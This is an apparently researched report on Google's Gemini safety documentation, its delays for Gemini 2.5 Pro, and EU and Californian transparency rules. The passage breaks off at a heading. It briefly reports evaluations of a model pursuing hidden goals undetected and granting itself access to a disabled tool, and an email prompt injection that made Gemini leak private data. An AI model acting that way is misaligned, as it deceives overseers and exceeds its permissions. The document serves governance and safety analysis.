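# Safety documentation for Google's Gemini models before and after EU and Californian transparency duties

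## The documents Google publishes about a Gemini model and the promises behind them

Gemini is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models take in text, images, audio, video and computer code, and they run in the Gemini app, Google Search and the services other companies use to build software. By mid-2025, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its latest models reached more than 1.5 billion people a month through the AI summaries in search results, and 400 million through the app.

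Anyone can try a released model, but outsiders rely on Google to tell them what went into its training and what Google's testers found when they checked whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Google publishes this information in three kinds of document: a model card, a technical report and a framework report. Until legal duties began in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, Google's own promises were the only commitments to publish them.

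### Three documents

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to users in March 2025, serves as the main example. Its model card is the shortest of the documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version of 9 May, briefly describes the model's design, training data and training chips, compares its benchmark scores with those of rival models, and lists intended uses and known limits. Most of the rest covers safety. Google lists the content it tries to keep the model from producing, such as hate speech and instructions for causing harm, and reports how an automated grader scored the model against the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations in text fell by 8.6%. The table gives only differences of this kind, so readers can see that the model improved but not how often it still breaks the rules. Google also cautions that it has changed the tests, so the results cannot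 be compared with those in earlier cards.

A technical report is a research paper on a whole model family. The one for Gemini 2.5 covers four models, and much of it concerns engineering and capabilities. Its safety chapter includes some of the absolute rates missing from the card's safety table. In one test, Google used other Gemini models to provoke dangerous-content violations, and the violation rate was 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another, an attacker hid instructions in an email to make Gemini leak a user's private data when asked to summarise the message. The most effective of three attack methods still worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of 500 scenarios. The report also explains how many attempts the model had in Google's tests, which tools it could use, and what counted as success.

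A framework report covers only the tests for severe risks. Google included these results in the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but published them separately for Gemini 3 Pro, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That report begins with threat models, which describe how a person might get from using the model to causing serious harm. For each area of risk, it then gives the level of capability that would worry Google, the verdict, the tests behind it and the findings of outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a one-page table of the same verdicts and a link to the longer report. Google DeepMind says on its web page about the framework that it generally publishes full results in the safety reports and summaries in the model cards.

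### Release stages and what counts as late

Google usually releases a leading model in stages. In an April 2025 submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that collects such accounts from AI companies, Google (2025) described testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted testers outside the company, then opening it to a small share of users. Google labels the later stages. An experimental version is an early one for people to try, a preview is closer to the finished product, and a generally available model is one Google offers as finished. Google can limit access to a chosen group at any stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an experimental version dated 25 March 2025 and a preview dated 6 May, with further versions in June.

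The labels matter because Google's promise in the May card was one technical report per model family, to follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that promise, a report cannot be late while Google still calls the model a preview, however many people are using it. If a model opens as an experiment on day 0, becomes a preview on day 40 and reaches general availability on day 85, a card published on day 60 is 60 days late, 20 days late or 25 days early, depending on which stage sets the deadline. Some models never reach general availability. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public index, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro and says in a footnote that Google released it only as an experimental model.

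The fairer date from which to expect a model card is the day outsiders first get access to the model, leaving aside Google's recruited testers. This is also the starting point that made the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card a controversy in the spring of 2025. Misuse can begin as soon as outsiders have the model, and Google's current rules for severe risks apply from then too. They call for an assessment before the first "external deployment", which Google defines as a release to anyone outside the company, though it may skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers. For any wider release, whatever its label, the results should exist by the first day and only need writing up. Waiting does have some merit, because early versions change quickly, and Google had to revise the Gemini 2.5 Pro card within weeks to cover a second version with different scores.

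### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The rules just mentioned are the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 and version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. The current version is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. Version 2.0 applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and version 3.0 applied to Gemini 3 Pro.

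The framework centres on critical capability levels. To set them, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Without mitigation, a model that reaches one of these levels poses a heightened risk of severe harm. Google may still release the model if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that others in the company can assess. For misuse risks, it may consider whether a rival's public model already has the same capability with weaker safeguards.

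Version 3.1 has four risk domains:

| Domain | Critical capability levels | Tracked capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives the same actors help that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Cyberattacks | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
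| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with added harm on a severe scale | None |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | Acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

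Google tests at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between rounds. To guard against this, Google sets alert thresholds far enough below the critical levels that a model still under its threshold is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round. This assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, though Google may simply move the threshold if the model is far from the critical level. Google described these thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels in the Gemini 2.5 documents, but as "marginally earlier" in the glossary of version 3.1. Google does not list this change among its revisions, and it may be loose drafting, but a thinner margin would give less warning.

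The main addition in version 3.1 is tracked capability levels. These cover capabilities that Google considers risky in themselves, though less so than those at critical levels, whereas an alert threshold is a sign that a critical level may be near. Reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment of the remaining risk and proportionate safeguards, but not the safety case. The definition of the tracked level for stealth matches, almost word for word, that of "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", a critical level Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) listed that level as exploratory and included no rule for accepting or refusing its risk. Version 3.1 lowered it from a critical to a tracked level and added such a rule.

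In a post, a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but found them vague. The two weapons levels differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and Google does not explain how it would tell the two apart. Nor does it explain which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. The GovAI member also criticised how little the framework commits Google to outside review.

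Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google would reassess an updated model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, Google does so only if it also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A clearly more capable update can therefore go without a new full assessment, which leaves less to report. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities. The framework does not commit Google to publishing a framework report for each model.

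### A model past the alert threshold: Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattacks

The cyber tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro show how these parts work together. At the time, a model reached the critical level if it could significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks and cut their overall cost to a tenth or less. Google cannot measure that directly, so it used 48 hacking exercises as a stand-in. They covered gathering information on a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. In each exercise, the model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google gave it 30 to 50 attempts and counted the exercise as solved if at least one succeeded.

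According to the technical report, the model solved 7 of 8 easy exercises, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced security professional. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level, because it still struggled with many of the hard exercises, which were most like real attacks. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach that level. It went ahead with the release, and its response plan was to test cyber skills more often and speed up work on safeguards.

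Google does not state what score the alert threshold required. It was probably no higher than 4 of the 12 hard exercises, since the May card shows that the March version had already crossed the threshold with that result. The score needed for the critical level is harder to infer, because the test measures exercises solved, while the level depends on a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Google's experts used their judgement to decide what solving half the hard exercises meant for that cost, and the report does not include the cost estimate that readers would need to check their conclusion. Outsiders can question that conclusion only because Google published the scores.

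### What Google promised before the law applied

In July 2023 Google and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect appropriate use, the effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It should also include results on dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

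This promise is fairly specific about content and requires a report for each release, but it sets no deadline. Its scope is open to argument because it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are models of mid-2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's own PaLM 2. If the frontier is fixed at those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly covered. If it moves as new models appear, a company could argue that any model less powerful than a rival's best is not covered. The phrase "currently released models" supports the fixed reading. The text also leaves unclear whether an experimental version open to the public is a "public release", although in ordinary English it is. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

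The second promise dates from 21 May 2024, when Google and fifteen other companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Google had published its own four days earlier. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these steps. The exception is wider than the one in the White House text. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. It should still share the fuller detail with trusted parties such as its home government, as appropriate. The companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing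 the risks. They reaffirmed that they would report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, again without giving a date.

Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that he expected the Seoul commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". To do that, the public needs the documents while the model they describe is still current, with enough detail to follow the reasoning from test results to conclusions. Google's index of model cards shows when each card was last updated, not when it first appeared. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, seven weeks after the May version. Each later release therefore has to be checked for how many days after first outside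 access each document appeared and what it contained.

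## March to August 2025: Gemini 2.5 models released before their safety documentation

On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, developers could use it in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out models, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Google described the model in its launch post as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". Within days Google also made it available to the app's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, TIME magazine later reported. Google published no model card, technical report or safety results with either release.

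### Twenty-two days without a model card

That same week, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and argued that Google had broken its promise to the White House. Google's launch post put the model within the scope of that promise. Transformer added that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, so a model that outperformed theirs might be close too.

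Google gave its first explanation on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch why there was no model card. According to TIME's summary of the interview, Doshi called the model an "experimental" release, offered in a limited way to collect feedback and make improvements. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch.

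When Nolan and Kahn's article appeared on 9 April, Google had still published no safety documentation for the model. It also had not answered their questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test AI models, had examined it. Google published the first model card a week later.

| Document | Date | Days after first outside access |
|---|---|---|
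| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, without severe-risk results | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, with severe-risk results added | 28 April 2025 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 technical report | 17 June 2025 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, latest update | 27 June 2025 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash model card | 15 April 2025, possibly an update | About 4 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model card | 1 August 2025 | 0 |

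Google probably took much longer to publish a card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model. According to VentureBeat, Google introduced the 2.0 family about three months before Gemini 2.5, which means December 2024. Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2025), a security analysis by a company that tests AI models, puts general availability at 5 February 2025. Google DeepMind's index dates the card 15 April. If Google first published it then, it came 69 days after Google began offering the model as a finished product, so experimental status cannot explain the delay. However, the date may be that of an update to an earlier version.

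The same index dates the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite card to 10 April, so three cards are dated within the week after the Fortune article. Google had already promised on 2 April to publish cards, so the press coverage may only have sped up the release of cards it was already preparing.

### What the April card left out

Google DeepMind's card of 16 April has seven numbered pages and a cover, though press reports counted six or eight. Most of it covers the model's design, training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Its only entry on severe risks is a mention of Frontier Safety Framework evaluations in a list of the kinds of testing Google had done. Google gave no scores from those evaluations, did not say whether the model had reached a critical capability level or an alert threshold, and did not mention outside testers. Readers therefore could not learn from the card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed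 the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google disclosed later.

The safety figures in the card came from automated tests of everyday harms, such as hate speech, and compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They changed considerably over the next two months:

| Change in rule violations compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | Text prompts | Image prompts |
|---|---|---|
| April card, March version of the model | −3.6 | −4.2 |
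| May card, March version | −7.0 | −0.8 |
| June technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | +1.8 |

The April and May cards describe the same version of the model, so the difference in their results must come from the tests, which Google said it had improved. By June the apparent gain on image prompts had become a small loss. After staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand, Google attributed such losses mostly to false alarms and minor violations. Revising a flawed test is good practice, but Google soon replaced the first card's results without publishing the old and new ones side by side with an explanation of what had changed.

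Google also made a promise in the April card. It would publish additional reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

### The severe-risk results, from April to June

Google published the results on 28 April, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version, according to TIME. Google DeepMind's 9 May version includes the results for the March model, with some corrections. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the critical levels.

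Google tested the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with multiple-choice questions and with open questions whose answers specialists assessed. The model's answers were accurate and detailed enough that they might lower the barriers at several stages of an attack, but it did not consistently help with the most difficult steps. Google itself ran no open-question tests on chemical weapons. Outside testers did include chemistry, but Google left their names and findings out of the card.

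Google also tested whether the model could deceive the people overseeing it. The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges, in which it had to pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion. It also solved 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges, which required it to understand and change the computer system it was running in, for example by giving itself access to a disabled tool.

The results on AI research are harder to interpret. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a human specialist several hours. In the May card, it reported that the model reached roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and concluded that the model was far from matching people. In the technical report of 17 June, Google instead combined many attempts and counted mainly the best ones, and the model scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written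 solutions, depending on the task.

Google still placed the model below the alert threshold. It said it had set the threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so AI systems should match people on them early. This argument is sensible, but Google made it only after the model had begun to match people, and it did not publish the threshold score. Google had no dedicated test in either document for the separate critical level on speeding up AI progress, and gave its verdict on that level as "Likely no".

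Google published the technical report when it had promised to. The report is dated 17 June, 84 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro became publicly available in March, and covers versions of the model up to that date.

The card had said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", but Google seems never to have published it in the promised form. By 9 May Google had removed the promise from the card. It may have thought the enlarged card fulfilled the promise, since that card contained the test results and came only 12 days after the promise. Google researchers also published a paper on the stealth and situational awareness tests, but it covered only one of the four risk domains. No regular series of reports on Gemini 2.5 followed.

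According to the May card, Google repeated some of the cyber tests for the version released on 6 May and relied on the March version's results for everything else. Google's alert thresholds are meant to allow this.

### Deep Think and the CBRN critical level

By contrast, Google released its next major model, Deep Think, on 1 August together with a 20-page card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. When Google presented the model in May, before the EU duties began to apply in August, it said it was taking extra time for severe-risk tests and advice from safety experts.

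The card contained Google's most serious finding up to that point. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Under the framework then in force, reaching the critical level meant substantially increasing the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached that level. It reversed the finding in its November 2025 documents for Gemini 3 Pro.

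The finding rested mainly on the judgement of fifteen experts, eight from inside Google and seven from outside. They worked through specific attack scenarios using the model without the safeguards that users would later face. They estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it was substantially more helpful than searching the web for some parts of an attack. Google withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, but a weaker one for leaving out the experts' overall estimates, which would have shown how close the decision was.

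Because of the doubt, Google added safeguards. It blocked dangerous answers and limited how much people could use the model. An automated system flagged possible misuse for human reviewers, who could have an offender's account disabled. Google also wrote an internal safety case, and its Responsibility and Safety Council, the body that decides on releases, reviewed it before launch. The card describes these measures but gives no results from the attempts to break them, and outsiders could not assess the safety case.

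Google also released Deep Think when outside testers had only interim CBRN and cyber results and had not finished their work on deception. Google's own tests used a preliminary version that differed slightly from the one it gave to users, though Google did not think the difference affected its conclusions. In the cyber tests, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard exercises, fewer than the 6 that Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Google had made some of the exercises harder in the meantime, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

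Despite these gaps, people assessing Deep Think's risks had far more information at release than the first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case also shows that Google could publish severe-risk results on release day when it chose to delay a release for them.

### Had Google finished testing before the release?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he thought results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or because it had finished them but decided to hold back the results until the model was available to everyone.

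Google's public statements support the second explanation, since both the spokesperson and Doshi said that testing came before release. But the 2 April statement, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, mentions only development and assurance evaluations, not the severe-risk tests. The cards raise further doubts. In the April card, Google wrote that it had carried out its evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. In the May card, it dropped those words and moved the framework tests to a separate section, where it explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels.

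This suggests that Google may have relied partly on an older model's results on 25 March and completed some of the new tests afterwards. If so, it may have learned that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold only after the public had the model. Google has not given dates for the tests, so the changes in wording do not prove this. Listing the test dates in the card would have settled the question.

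### The lawmakers' letter and Google's defence

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The 60 UK lawmakers who signed it came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, accuses Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. The lawmakers asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when.

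Google rejected the accusation. It had told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". A spokesperson now said that it was fulfilling them and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The spokesperson also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google acknowledged that the UK institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

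The strength of this defence depends on which part of the Seoul commitments is at issue, and its weakest argument is that the model was experimental. Companies promised to assess risks before "deploying" a model, and the commitments make no exception for experiments. Doshi described a limited release, but by then Google had given the model to all of the app's free users. The "experimental" label also had little to do with the model itself. Google published the April card for a "preview", but the card's benchmark scores came from the experimental version of 25 March, and in May Google changed the name in the card back to "experimental", so it had documented the same model that it had earlier considered too experimental for a card.

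The exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information do not cover the delay either. Google published the severe-risk results in late April, and nothing suggests they were more dangerous to publish or more commercially sensitive in March.

Google has a better case on timing. It promised transparency at Seoul but accepted no deadline, so publishing a model card after 22 days and test results after 34 does not clearly break the wording of its promise. The delays still defeated much of the promise's purpose, because people were using the model without the information. TIME reported that OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

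The strongest charge is that Google broke its promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing models. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about this in April, and its updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI's background document *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says that Google's later reports up to June did not name them either or state whether governments had taken part, and calls this an explicit violation. Google eventually named the testers five months after the release, in answer to a journalist. It could defend this by saying that this commitment has no deadline either, but such a late reply to a journalist is hard to describe as public transparency. The UK institute's late access is a lesser problem, because companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

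The letter states that "only a minimal 'model card' appeared" a month after the release, but does not mention the severe-risk results of 28 April, the technical report or the Deep Think card. By August its complaint about missing test results was out of date, though its complaints about deadlines and outside testers still stood. Google's reported replies included no timeline for future reports, but its current framework comes closer to what the lawmakers meant by deployment.

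## What EU and Californian law require, and from when

Google's promises had no deadlines, which it could cite to defend its late Gemini 2.5 documents. Two laws have since set deadlines. Developers that follow the code of practice for the EU's AI Act must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, a detailed report on an advanced model by the time it reaches the European market. They have to publish a summary of the report only in some circumstances. California's SB 53 requires a much shorter report, but the developer must publish it by the time it deploys the model.

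### When the duties began

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for models that reach the market on or after this date |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53, including its transparency reports |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the EU duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

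For the first year, the EU duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them. It could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if companies had signed the code but not yet carried out all their commitments, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in full.

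The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, but models released before then have two extra years to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro has been on the market since March 2025, so Google has until August 2027 to make it comply. Google released Deep Think on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still gives August 2025 as the start of the duties, August 2026 as the start of fines and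 August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, as Goodwin recounts in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 has no lenient first year. It also has no separate date for older models, because a developer must publish a report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model already in use on 1 January 2026 needs no report until its developer deploys a substantially modified version.

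### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be long before release. The developer can argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, but if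 the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model crossed it.

Google's leading models fall into this group. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example in a statement on the AI Act website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

### Model documentation under Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under the current text of the Act, which is available in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

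- It must keep technical documentation for regulators, covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing power and energy use, and the results of its evaluations. It hands this over only when the AI Office asks.
- It must give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. This covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data, and how to integrate it. The provider must offer this information without waiting for a request.
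- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office.

Of these documents, the Act requires providers to publish only the training summary. The information for other companies is most like a model card. Providers may find it easiest to put that information online, since almost anyone can sign up to build on their models, but Article 53 does not require them to.

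Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the text, which requires providers to document their adversarial testing but does not mention a report for each release.

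The Transparency chapter of the code of practice contains a standard form for the Article 53 documentation, which signatories promise to keep accurate, secure and up to date, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For models with systemic risk, the Safety and Security chapter also requires detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and how the model fits into larger AI systems. The company must keep these records for at least ten years after release and give them to the AI Office on request.

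### What the EU Model Report contains

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires a report for each model. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying with the Act. Google signed the code, so it has accepted the Model Report and its deadlines. However, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

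The Model Report begins with a description of the model. The company must explain how it built the model, what the model can do, how it differs from the company's other models, and how people use or will use it, including any use in developing or testing other AI models. The company must also describe each version it offers and how it wants the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. It must supply the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message.

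To justify proceeding, the company must then explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed for errors in its tests and for later gains in capability. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

Most of the remaining material is evidence. For each relevant evaluation, the company must give all the results and explain how it ran and scored the test, how it got the best performance out of the model, and how the scores compare with human scores, where a comparison exists. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The examples let the AI Office check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or something else, such as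 the model refusing to answer.

The report must also estimate each systemic risk and compare the model with its safeguards to the model at its most capable. The company must describe the safeguards and their weaknesses, its security measures, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, or why it used none. It must also tell the AI Office about anything that could change the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method or written reasoning that has become harder for people to follow.

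All signatories must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These correspond closely to the four domains in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A Model Report differs from the public Gemini 2.5 documents mainly in the reasoning it must include, which covers risk estimates and a detailed justification. Google would therefore find it much harder to omit the cost estimate behind a conclusion about cyber risk, as it did in its public documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

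### When the EU Model Report is due

The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if users pay nothing.

This definition has no exception for experimental versions or previews and no minimum number of users, so early access for a small group of European customers can start the duty. The form of access does not matter either, as the Commission counts downloads, cloud services, programming interfaces and the provider's own apps. A model that Google offered to European users only inside the Gemini app would therefore count.

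Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, notes that in the final version, every example of placing a model on the market refers to the EU market. A company that launches a model first in the United States can therefore deliver its report later, when the model reaches the EU market. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

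Testing a model before release does not count as placing it on the market, so a company can give the model to recruited testers without triggering the duty. Early-access programmes are harder to classify when customers use the model for real work and also report problems. The words "in the course of a commercial activity" suggest that most such programmes count as placing the model on the market.

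The duty may begin before anyone outside the company has access to the model. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use in the EU. Purely internal processes are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. Read literally, this means a company could owe a Model Report for an advanced model that only its own European staff use. The Commission's later FAQ describes qualifying internal use more narrowly, as use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects people's rights, so it is uncertain whether the duty extends that far.

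The code allows one delay. A company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. This report does not have to include the test results.

This delay covers only the delivery of the report. The company must complete its full risk assessment and decide that the risks are acceptable before the model reaches the market. Unless an exception applies, that assessment must include tests by independent outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Under these rules, a company could not release a model first and finish some of the severe-risk tests afterwards, as Google may have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also struggle to justify releasing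 a model before outside testers had finished their work, as happened with Deep Think.

### Updates to a model already on the EU market

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. The definition concerns changes that affect a product's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems. It does not determine when a new version of Gemini needs a new Model Report.

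The Commission has also set a threshold for companies that modify another company's model. They take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold does not apply when Google updates its own models.

For a signatory's own updates, the code has a different test. The company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for accepting the risks. Examples include:

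- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better test methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was wrong.

When the company itself makes such a change to the model, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It has five business days from the report's internal approval to give the AI Office access to the updated report, so the AI Office may see it a few days after users get the new version. The 15-day delay is also available for updates. For events outside the company's control, the code requires only that the company update the report within a "reasonable amount of time".

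The company must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and available tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every systemic risk.

A company therefore has some discretion to treat an upgrade as a new model or as another version of an existing one. Under the code, one model can have many versions, with different training, tools or safeguards. The company must produce a Model Report when it releases a new model, but a new version requires an immediate update to the existing report only if the change materially undermines the company's earlier argument. The code gives no precise test for telling the two apart, and whether the upgrade has a new version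 number does not settle the question.

### Lighter treatment for similarly safe models

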